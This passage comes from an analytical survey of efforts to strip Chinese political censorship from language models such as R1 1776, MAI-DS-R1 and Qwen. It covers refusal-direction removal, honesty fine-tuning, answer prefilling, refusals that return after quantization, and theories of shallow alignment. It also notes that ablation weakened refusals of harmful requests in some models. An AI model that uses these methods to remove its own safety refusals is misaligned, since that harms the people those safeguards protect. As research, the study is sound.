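Many of the new answers gave the official line. The original model had always refused in English to discuss the detention camps in Xinjiang, while in Chinese it called reports of them a complete lie. The edited model gave almost the same denial in English. Its overall score on a general benchmark hardly changed, going from 0.4345 to 0.4285. Lin gives no figures for harmful requests.

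Qwen 2 refused over 80 percent fewer of these questions in Chinese than in English, the reverse of what Pan and Xu found in other models. Lin had picked the questions because the model refused them in English, which exaggerates the difference.

He concluded that people who object to the official line should avoid Qwen 2's chat version and use a model that someone else has fine-tuned from the base version. He gives the Dolphin models as an example and thinks they have few or none of these problems, but he reports no count of their answers. Such models skip Alibaba's main post-training, but not the instruction data that the company mixed into Qwen 2's base training.

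### How Perplexity made R1 1776

The best-known retrained model is R1 1776, which the San Francisco company Perplexity released in mid-February 2025, about a month after DeepSeek published R1. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) interprets "1776", the year of the American Declaration of Independence, as a claim that Perplexity had freed the model from China's authoritarian system.

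Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes Perplexity's account of its data. Human experts identified about 300 topics that the Communist Party censors. Perplexity built a classifier to recognise these topics in several languages and ran it on its users' questions. It kept about 40,000 questions that the classifier flagged with high confidence, all from users who had agreed to let the company train on them, and left out any that contained personal information.

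Perplexity then produced a factual answer to each question, with written reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on them. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company described finding accurate, well-reasoned answers as one of its biggest challenges but didn't disclose where they came from. Outsiders therefore can't check the answers or tell whose account of events they follow.

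In Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the model's download page, the company describes a test with more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges rated how likely each model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* gives the results:

| Model | Answers rated as censored |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 73% |
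| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 5% |
| o3-mini | about 1% |
| GPT-4o | 0% |
| R1 1776 | 0% |

The test measures whether a model is forthcoming, so a confident falsehood could pass. It also seems to define censorship broadly. Naseh and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 censored only 13.4 percent of their English questions, even though they had chosen questions that R1 censored. Perplexity's judges may have counted cautious answers as censored when Naseh's team would have accepted them, or V3 may have done worse in languages other than English.

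R1 1776 kept nearly all of R1's measured reasoning ability. On three of four public benchmarks, the two models' scores differed by a few tenths of a percentage point. The largest gap was on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, where the score fell from 80.96 to 79.8 percent, equivalent to about a third of one problem out of 30.

### Independent tests of its answers

Naseh and colleagues asked R1 1776 their 10,030 questions through Perplexity's online service. The model censored none of them, which is strong evidence that it answers such questions in English.

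The evidence on accuracy is less favourable to the fine-tuned model. When the researchers got the original R1 to reason before answering, it gave full answers to almost 98 percent of the same questions. They then had GPT-4.1 and o3, both OpenAI models, choose which model's answers were more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answers 58 percent of the time, and o3 chose them 62.5 percent of the time.

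One question was about the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin. R1 1776's answer described him as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform. GPT-4.1 marked both claims as false and chose R1's answer, which traced his activism to the Democracy Wall movement.

These comparisons measure which answer the judges preferred, but not how often either model was wrong. The judges may also have favoured a certain style or length. Even so, the result suggests that R1 did not need Perplexity's training data to learn the facts, and that retraining may have introduced errors.

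R1 1776 did worse in Chinese. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* describes how a developer known as xlr8harder tested it with 50 requests, such as one for an essay on censorship under the Great Firewall. R1 1776 refused many of the requests written in Chinese. The developer suspected "generalization failure", meaning that what a model learns in one language may not carry over to another. Perplexity's training questions came from its own users, so perhaps few were in Chinese. Another possible explanation is how the company stored the model's weights.

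### Refusals that returned after compression

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched for refusals by prompting each model to name topics it would avoid and then write six requests about each topic. If the model refused at least half of them, they counted the topic as forbidden and used it to search for related ones. Because this automated search doesn't rely on a fixed list of questions, it can find refusals that a developer didn't think to test for.

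The researchers first tried the method on Tulu 3, an American model whose safety training data are public. They found 83 percent of the 36 topics it had learned to refuse, compared with 77 percent when they asked the model for a list.

They then tested a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. Perplexity had made it from DeepSeek-R1-70B, a distilled model based on Meta's Llama 3.3, whereas the main R1 1776 has 671 billion weights. The researchers ran it at two levels of numerical precision:

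- At full precision, with 16 bits for each weight, it refused none of the politically sensitive topics.
- With the weights compressed to 8 bits, it refused ten of twelve groups of such topics, including Taiwan, human rights and censorship.

The difference appeared in both English and Chinese. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed model left its reasoning empty and gave a stock refusal, as R1 often does. The full-precision model described the protests and the crackdown.

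Both versions came from the same trained weights, so compression is the most likely cause of the difference. Perplexity's online service had the same problem. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the service was running a compressed model, while the company had tested an uncompressed one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

These dates may explain why the other tests disagree. The article about xlr8harder's test describes R1 1776 as a few weeks old, so the test probably predates the fix. If xlr8harder used Perplexity's service, compression could have caused some of the Chinese refusals. Naseh and colleagues published in May 2025 and may have tested the service after the fix.

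### Why compression might undo retraining

Eight bits can represent only 256 values, so compression rounds each weight to the nearest one. *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, a forum discussion of the result, contains two related guesses. One is that fine-tuning moved the weights by less than a rounding step, so rounding returned them to their old values. The other is that the model's learned tendency to answer was too fragile to survive numerical error.

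The first guess can't be quite right, because rounding removes some of the changes made by fine-tuning and enlarges others. Suppose the available values are 0.005 apart and fine-tuning raises every weight by 0.0015. A weight that goes from 0.1000 to 0.1015 rounds to 0.100 both before and after, so its change disappears. But a weight that goes from 0.1015 to 0.1030 rounds to 0.100 before and 0.105 after, so its change becomes more than three times as large.

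If the original weights are spread evenly between the available values, 30 percent of them will move up a full step and 70 percent won't move at all. The average change is still 0.0015 (30 percent of 0.005), so rounding adds noise to the effect of retraining but doesn't cancel it on average. The noise could matter if the new behaviour depends on precise changes to a few weights, which is closer to the second guess. One commenter suggested measuring how far fine-tuning had moved the weights, which would help settle the question.

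Another commenter pointed out that DeepSeek trained R1 with 8-bit numbers, so compression might partly restore its original behaviour. This could apply to the large R1 1776 but doesn't explain the result for the 70-billion-parameter version, which is based on Llama.

It is also unclear how much the 70-billion-parameter model censored before Perplexity retrained it. Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-70B refused all twelve groups of politically sensitive topics, but Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15 percent of its answers to their English questions. Casademunt and colleagues left it out of their study because it stated far fewer falsehoods than the full R1.

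The results may differ because Rager and colleagues used requests that the model itself had written, while Naseh and colleagues used mostly questions from social media. Testing the 70-billion-weight models on both sets, at both levels of precision, would show whether compression restores refusals in general or only on certain requests.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as a "substantial but partly editable component" of what the model learned. R1 1776 fits that description. Fine-tuning changed its answers to thousands of questions, but the refusals returned in at least one compressed version.

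### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft also retrained R1 in 2025 and tried to make the model safer at the same time. *MAI-DS-R1*, the model's download page, lists about 350,000 training examples in several languages on topics where people had reported bias, nearly nine times as many as Perplexity used. It also lists 110,000 safety and refusal examples from the public data for Tulu 3.

According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* page on Azure, its cloud service, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning and answers for both sets. Microsoft doesn't explain how it obtained good answers on topics that R1 normally evades. Without source material, R1 could only have used facts already in its weights. But Microsoft also says it wanted to fill "information gaps" in R1, so either Microsoft gave R1 additional information or the gaps were mostly facts that R1 had learned but withheld.

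For its main test, Microsoft used 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics that R1 blocked. According to the download page, MAI-DS-R1 "blocked" 99.3 percent of them, evidently a mistake for "unblocked", which leaves about 23 prompts unanswered. R1 1776 answered equally often, so Microsoft's much larger dataset gave its model no advantage on this measure.

MAI-DS-R1 scored higher than R1 1776 on what Microsoft calls satisfaction, a scale from 0 to 4 for how relevant an answer is to the question. Replies that change the subject score low, but an answer that repeats the official line on Taiwan could still be relevant, so the score doesn't measure accuracy.

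Microsoft has better evidence that retraining preserved the model's other behaviour. MAI-DS-R1 performed about as well as R1 on tests of knowledge and reasoning. On 320 prompts about subjects such as cybercrime, harassment, and chemical and biological threats, it produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1 1776. The extra safety examples are a likely reason. Microsoft gives no figures on whether those examples also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

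In the comparison, R1 1776's score on a set of mathematics problems in Chinese fell significantly, while MAI-DS-R1 did especially well on them. Perplexity had not reported this drop, and the four public benchmarks it used could not have shown it because they are in English. Training a model to answer political questions can apparently damage an unrelated skill in one language but not in another.

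All these figures come from Microsoft, which was comparing its own model with a competitor's. Independent testing has since become harder. In January 2026, OpenRouter's page for the model, *MAI DS R1*, showed that no provider had offered it since 12 December 2025. Researchers can still download the model, but they need enough computing power to run 671 billion weights.

### Whether retraining favours another government

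None of the tests of R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 described above measured whether the models had started to favour another government. A model that answered frankly about Xinjiang but had become more reluctant to criticise the United States could still score well on all of them.

This could happen unintentionally. Perplexity chose its 300 topics because the Chinese government censors them, so many of the 40,000 training answers probably described wrongdoing by that government. If the data contained no comparable answers about other countries, the model might learn to criticise China in particular. All three Western models that Bladon and Bent tested became less favourable to China during ordinary post-training.

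Naseh and colleagues come closest to testing this. They compared answers from R1 1776 and the original R1 with those of OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Once the original R1 had reasoned, its answers were closer than R1 1776's in about 70 percent of cases. Perplexity's training therefore didn't simply make R1 resemble that American model. But o3-mini-high's answers don't represent the American government's position, and the questions were about China.

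Researchers could measure this directly with existing tests. They could put Bladon and Bent's invented disputes to both R1 and the retrained models, and check whether the preference for China falls to zero or becomes a preference against it. They could also ask matched control questions about American subjects, such as the Kent State shootings. An even-handed model should be as frank about these as about Tiananmen.

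### Training for honesty on unrelated subjects

Casademunt and colleagues instead trained two Qwen3 models on examples of honesty unrelated to Chinese politics. In one typical example, an assistant instructed to play down car trouble tells a driver that grinding brakes are harmless. The driver asks whether that was honest, and the assistant admits that the advice was dangerous. The models learned from the admission, not the bad advice. Qwen3-32B wrote the most effective examples, in which the first answer was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive.

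The researchers also tested publicly available versions of both models from which someone had removed a refusal direction, as Lin had done with Qwen 2. The table shows results on the researchers' 90 questions about sensitive topics. The first three columns of figures are averages over single answers, and the last two pool ten answers to each question, as in the earlier comparison of normal chat and plain text.

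| Model | Refusals | Facts stated per answer | Answers that contradict a fact | Facts stated, ten answers | Facts contradicted, ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, original | 17.6% | 14.1% | 45.4% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, refusal direction removed | 0.6% | 24.5% | 57.8% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, honesty training | 0.9% | 52.3% | 37.0% | 73.2% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, original | 6.4% | 44.9% | 36.6% | 68.8% | 22.2% |
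| Qwen3-32B, refusal direction removed | 0.8% | 61.2% | 23.4% | 85.7% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, honesty training | 4.1% | 55.4% | 32.9% | 77.3% | 16.6% |

The results for Qwen3-VL-8B show most clearly why refusals and accuracy need separate tests. Both methods nearly eliminated the model's refusals. But removing the refusal direction led to falsehoods in more of its answers, much as Lin had seen in Qwen 2. Honesty training instead reduced the falsehoods and more than tripled the number of facts in an average answer.

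Qwen3-32B, the larger model, did better with the refusal direction removed than with honesty training. The people who removed it had also lightly fine-tuned the models to repair any damage, which may have helped. Qwen3-32B also had less to gain from honesty training, since it already stated more than two-thirds of the facts over ten answers.

No method that Casademunt and colleagues tried removed all the false answers. After honesty training, 37 percent of the smaller model's answers still contradicted at least one fact, compared with 4 percent for GPT-4.1 mini, the American model that supplied the facts.

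Honesty training also had a mixed effect on the models' ability to recognise their own falsehoods. Casademunt and colleagues showed the trained models answers from their original versions, presented these as the models' own, and asked about faults in them. Balanced accuracy rose from 34 to 63 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B but fell from 75 to 61 percent for Qwen3-32B. Both trained models reported faults in at least half of the true answers, so they may have learned to confess when asked as well as to tell the truth.

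### The effect of ordinary chat data

As a control, Casademunt and colleagues trained the models on Alpaca, a standard set of everyday requests and answers not designed to teach honesty. The models' answers on sensitive topics still became more truthful, which makes it harder to explain why honesty training works. Perhaps any further training weakens what a model learned about censorship, or perhaps ordinary helpful answers encourage honesty.

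They then replaced Alpaca's answers, which a Western model had written, with DeepSeek-V3.2's answers to the same questions, and the improvement disappeared. Honesty scores fell according to the main text, but were quite similar to the original model's according to an appendix. The safest reading is that the DeepSeek answers didn't help and may have done harm.

If any further training were enough to weaken censorship, training on DeepSeek's answers should have helped too. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the original Alpaca answers may have led the models to adopt "non-Chinese values". Some of the improvement would then be a switch from one political bias to another, which the test about other governments is meant to detect.

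Other results from the same study count against this as a general explanation. Honesty examples written by Qwen models mostly worked better than similar ones written by Claude, so a model can become more truthful without learning from Western text. DeepSeek's answers may also have differed from Alpaca's in length or style. The researchers compared the datasets on only ten questions, so small differences could easily be due to chance. A larger test could use answers to the Alpaca questions from several Chinese and several Western models, and ask the retrained models about American subjects as well as Chinese ones.

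The study measured honesty and didn't establish whether the trained models kept their other abilities and safety refusals. Casademunt and colleagues also tested two Chinese models from 2026, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, but only with different prompts because they considered the models too large to fine-tune. Both stated far more facts under those prompts, so they have plenty of suppressed knowledge that fine-tuning could draw out.

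## What it means to say that trained values form a layer

Post-training may add a layer of new behaviour over what a model learned earlier and leave that earlier learning intact. Frank describes censorship in Chinese models this way. He says post-training teaches a model "routing", a rule that determines whether it refuses, gives the official line or answers factually once it has detected a sensitive topic. In his account, the model learns no new facts about Tiananmen or Tibet at this stage.

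The idea that trained values form a layer combines four claims, and each can be true without the others. The table shows what each claim predicts, one earlier result that supports it, and one that counts against it.

| Claim | Prediction | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier knowledge survives | The model can state specific facts that nobody supplied | DeepSeek-R1-0528 stated 26 percent of withheld facts in chat and 87 percent in plain text | Qwen3-8B named the wrong events after Frank removed its political direction |
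| A little training undoes the change | Brief fine-tuning on other subjects restores the earlier behaviour | Honesty training raised the share of facts Qwen3-VL-8B stated from 26 to 73 percent | 37 percent of its answers still contradicted a fact |
| The change stays within its topics | Post-training has no effect on other subjects | Nine models answered matched control questions neutrally | Qwen2.5 favoured China as much in routine disputes as in charged ones |
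| The change is separate from other trained behaviour | Removing censorship leaves safety refusals intact | An 80-billion-weight Qwen3 model lost most political refusals and still refused 99 percent of harmful requests | Two 4-billion-weight models also became less likely to refuse harmful requests |

Value training can leave a model's earlier knowledge intact and still be hard to reverse. It can also be easy to reverse and still affect every subject, since a rule such as "favour China" is short but applies to any dispute. If a censored model can still name the statue in Tiananmen Square, that is evidence only that its earlier knowledge survives.

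That claim has the best evidence of the four. The evidence that the change stays within its topics is more mixed. Official-line answers mostly stay within those topics, but Qwen2.5's preference for China extends beyond them.

Another of Frank's results bears on whether censorship is a distinct part of a model. Frank randomly resampled the 48 prompts 1,000 times and recomputed the political direction each time. In Qwen3-8B and the two Qwen3.5 models, the direction hardly changed, with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.95. In GLM-4 and Microsoft's Phi-4, the similarity was between 0.55 and 0.83. Post-training may have given the Qwen models a clear signal that the others lack, but the comparison covers only five models, and the three stable ones come from one company.

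The answer may also depend on the training method. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO, a common form of preference training, makes a model less toxic through small changes spread across the whole network. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned a model on artificial tasks and found a "wrapper" near the output end. The 2024 paper suggests that preference training spreads its changes because it penalises moving far from the original model. If so, censorship taught through example answers might be easier to locate than censorship taught through preferences. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that finding a localised refusal mechanism does not mean safety as a whole is "merely an appended filter".

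### The main argument, premise by premise

The usual argument for a layer of censorship has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The base model states facts about a sensitive topic.
2. The chat model built on it withholds them.
3. Fine-tuning on unrelated subjects brings the facts back.
4. Post-training therefore added the withholding on top of knowledge that it left in place.

The evidence for these premises comes from different models. Qwen3.5-9B's base version outputs the facts, but Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which are from the previous generation. Qwen3.5-9B would be a good model for testing all three premises together, because it has a public base version and is small enough to fine-tune with little compute.

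The first premise holds for plain text, but Qwen3.5-9B's base version already deflects some questions under the chat template. It may not be the only base model with some assistant behaviour. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) leaves Qwen3-8B's base version out of its safety tests because it "already incorporates" safety training, but doesn't explain how they know this. If they are right, a comparison of Qwen's base and chat versions starts after some of the relevant training. The facts would still have survived, but the withholding would have begun before what the developer calls post-training.

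The second premise requires the chat model to have the facts it leaves out. Qwen3-32B clearly has most of them. Qwen3-8B probably has them too, but Frank's intervention removed its accurate recall along with its refusals, so the intervention did not remove only a censorship rule.

The premise also applies only when a model withholds facts. When Qwen2.5 sides with an invented country that has a Chinese-sounding name, it isn't hiding a fact that fine-tuning could recover. At most, fine-tuning could restore the base version's apparent neutrality.

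Bladon and Bent mixed the languages of the scenario and the question, and Qwen2.5's score for this preference fell in steps as more of the prompt was in Chinese. It was +3.09 with both in English, +2.52 with only the scenario in Chinese, +2.40 with only the question in Chinese and +1.86 with both in Chinese. This also doesn't look much like a rule that a cue switches on, which would more likely produce one large drop, although averages over many scenarios could hide one.

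The third premise is true of only some unrelated data. Training the Qwen3 models on everyday requests made them more truthful when the answers came from a Western model, but not when they came from DeepSeek.

Successful fine-tuning may have removed the habit of withholding, or it may have added a second habit that overrides the first. The refusals that returned in a compressed version of R1 1776 fit the second explanation better. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one in its fourth line. The knowledge survived post-training, but the withholding may not be a separate part that can be removed.

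### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis is a general theory behind the idea of a layer. Zhou and colleagues stated it in 2023, as quoted in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026). It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", meaning base training, and that post-training then teaches the model which formats to use when it talks to people. Zhou and colleagues supported this by turning a base model into a capable assistant with 1,000 examples.

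Critics replied that if the capabilities were already there, a few examples should bring a model to its best performance, and on many tasks they don't. Vergara-Browne and colleagues think the two sides disagree partly because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial". They propose to measure how much information someone has to add to a model to reach a given score:

C(*T*, *δ* | *θ*) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least *δ* on task *T* when it can use a model with weights *θ*

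The program contains everything that adapts the model, such as compressed training examples, a prompt or new weights. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that works, so the researchers looked for short working programs, whose lengths give an upper limit on that minimum.

The three base models tested solved between 3 and 30 percent of a set of school mathematics problems without help, but a program of only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72 percent. Getting the best performance out of a base model could take a much longer program, up to about 6 gigabytes for the smallest, SmolLM3. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no further gain, partly because the developers had included training problems from the same collection in post-training. On this evidence, post-training mostly makes existing abilities easier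 to reach.

The study covered mathematics, translation and following instructions, but not political values. Its measure is still easy to apply to censorship. In the test by Casademunt and colleagues, 16 factual questions and answers in the prompt were enough to bypass most of the censorship DeepSeek had trained into R1-0528. A low figure on this measure doesn't show how many subjects the training affected, because a short program can also change a model's behaviour on every subject.

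*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) used a stricter definition. It counted as superficial only what a base model gains from changes to its final step, which turns activations into probabilities for the next token. Such changes were enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but the changed model still did worse than the chat model on mathematics and truthfulness. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that knowledge can be easy to reach without being readable at the final step, and that changing only this step gave poor results for the amount of information it took.

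The contrast between safety and truthfulness still resembles a result from the Chinese models. Honesty training nearly ended Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals but left most of its false answers in place. Refusing seems to be a more superficial habit than giving false answers.

### Safety training and the first words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training often changes a model's probabilities mainly for the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment. After those tokens, the chat model continues much as its base version would.

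Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training a model to refuse can mostly change the start of its answers. A base model seldom opens an answer with an apology, but once an apology is there, it gives the rest of a refusal a high probability. Training on an example raises each token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.02 and a later word 0.95, then 1 − *p* is 0.98 for "Sorry" and 0.05 for the later word. Most of the learning therefore happens at the start, which Lyu and colleagues prove for training on example answers and for DPO, assuming that *p* comes close to 1 later in the answer.

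The researchers measured *p* in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 256 harmful requests with prepared answers. It rose sharply after the first few tokens but did not approach 1. They argue that even 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, which can be worded in many ways. At 0.5 the push on a single token is still half its maximum, so the proof doesn't strictly apply. The effect could still occur because pushes towards different wordings partly cancel out.

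For Chinese models, the theory predicts that a factual opening will lead to a factual answer. Casademunt and colleagues tested this by starting the chat model's answer with a rephrasing of the question. Both Qwen3 models then stated more facts, but Qwen3-VL-8B also stated more falsehoods, so its official-line answers can't depend on the opening alone. However, Qwen3-VL-8B always writes out its reasoning first, which makes the method less effective.

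The theory could explain long official-line answers as well as short refusals. Base models were trained on a lot of Chinese state media, so after one sentence in that style they could continue in it for a page without further training. Researchers could check this by running Qwen2.5-7B's base and chat versions over the same official-line answer and comparing the probability each assigns to every token. If the two agree after the first sentence, post-training has taught the model little more than how to start such an answer.

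Other work suggests that the effect of training can go deeper. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signal of harmful text grows stronger as the answer gets longer. The signal is clearest at the chat template's tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, even when researchers reinsert them partway through the answer. If political censorship works similarly, removing the template may release so many facts because it removes the tokens where the model's assessment is concentrated.

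Developers can also train models in ways that avoid the problem. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before committing to an answer. Training changed the model's probabilities throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision. The Qwen3 model that wrote itself instructions to avoid anything negative about China may resemble this model more than one that has only learned to begin with an apology.

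### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models tend to return to their base training when someone trains them further. They call this elasticity, by analogy with springs. Their theory treats a model as a compressed record of all its training data, with limited room. New data takes up some of that room, and the smaller an earlier dataset is, the more the model's fit to it suffers:

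|*D*| × Δ is about the same for every earlier dataset

Here |*D*| is the size of the dataset and Δ is how much the model's fit to it worsens. If a developer used 10,000 times as much text for base training as for post-training, the fit to the post-training data would worsen 10,000 times as much as the fit to the base-training data.

A weakness of the theory is that it doesn't account for the order of training. A few thousand state-media articles changed Llama 2's political answers a great deal when they came at the end of its training.

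To test for elasticity, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe or cheerful text and then on a smaller number of unsafe or gloomy examples. Models trained on more safe or cheerful examples lost that behaviour faster. Larger Qwen models also lost it faster, as did versions of TinyLlama, a small model, that had been trained on more text before the experiment. But the second round of examples taught the opposite behaviour, so the models may have been learning that behaviour as well as returning to how they behaved before the first round.

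Huang and colleagues separated these two effects. In one experiment, they trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B to refuse harmful requests and then trained them on Alpaca's ordinary requests. The models became less safe, even though those ordinary requests have little to do with safety.

They also found that repetitive training wears off faster. In the simplest version of their theory, the pull back towards earlier behaviour depends on the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens. If every refusal opens with the same word, the sum is 1² = 1. If four openings are equally common, it is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and the pull is a quarter as strong. As the theory predicts, models in the experiments that had learned one fixed refusal lost their safety faster than models that had learned varied ones.

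Stock refusals should therefore be easier to train away than official-line answers, which vary in wording. This fits the effect of honesty training on Qwen3-VL-8B. If this is right, Qwen's move from refusals to official-line answers has also made its censorship harder to reverse, whether or not Alibaba intended that.

The effect of DeepSeek's answers to the Alpaca questions conflicts with the simple theory of elasticity, which predicts that they should have weakened censorship too. Huang and colleagues' version is compatible with the result because it also considers the direction in which new data pushes a model. DeepSeek's answers may have pushed the Qwen3 models back towards the behaviour they were losing.

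Some effects of training also remain after it is reversed. Huang and colleagues trained a behaviour into a model, reversed it until the model scored about the same as at the start, and then repeated the first training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the model relearned the behaviour. A Chinese model retrained to answer freely could likewise relearn censorship unusually quickly. These were short experiments on models of 2 to 8 billion weights, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the theory holds at industrial scale.

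### Other trained values

The best argument for treating other trained values as a layer is that these mechanisms have nothing to do with politics. Every developer uses far more text for base training than for post-training, whether the aim is patriotism, politeness or honesty. Huang and colleagues saw rapid reversal of safety training, of the sentiment trained into film reviews, and of emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on many subjects. A few steps of harmless training removed most of that bad behaviour, so a disposition can be broad and still be easy to reverse.

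Censorship, however, is unusually easy to reverse. A withheld fact is specific and appears in many documents in the base training text, so the model can return to it. A model that lost its trained honesty or concern for the user would have no such specific behavior to return to, because the same text contains both honest and dishonest people. Developers can also reinforce a general disposition in every kind of request, from medical questions to computer code. Under Huang and colleagues' theory, such varied training should be harder to reverse than training on a few hundred similar answers about Taiwan. Emergent misalignment is a poor guide to how durable these dispositions are, because it comes from brief training on narrow data, even though its effects spread widely.

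Base training may also affect how deeply later training instils values. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), models that had seen their base training data under different schedules behaved almost equally well after the same fine-tuning. But one group was more likely to misbehave when given prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. Fine-tuning had hidden the difference without removing it, and how much remained depended on the earlier training.

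Frank tried to extend the routing account to gender stereotypes, using eight stereotyped and eight neutral prompts on one model. Frank found a direction from these prompts, but removing it did not change the model's answers. According to Frank, this is because post-training had not attached a strong rule to the concept. A change in the answers would also have counted as support for routing, so the test is weak evidence that the account applies beyond censorship.

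Findings about censored facts are a reasonable guide to other narrow restrictions, such as a company's ban on discussing its competitors, but a poor guide to a model's general character, which developers reinforce across many subjects. Researchers could compare the two kinds of training in Qwen2.5, which has both a narrow habit of giving the official line and a broad preference for China. They could fine-tune it on everyday requests and measure both at regular intervals, along with its refusals of harmful requests. All three should weaken together if trained behaviour is fragile because the post-training data is small, whereas the preference for China should outlast the official line if breadth protects a value.
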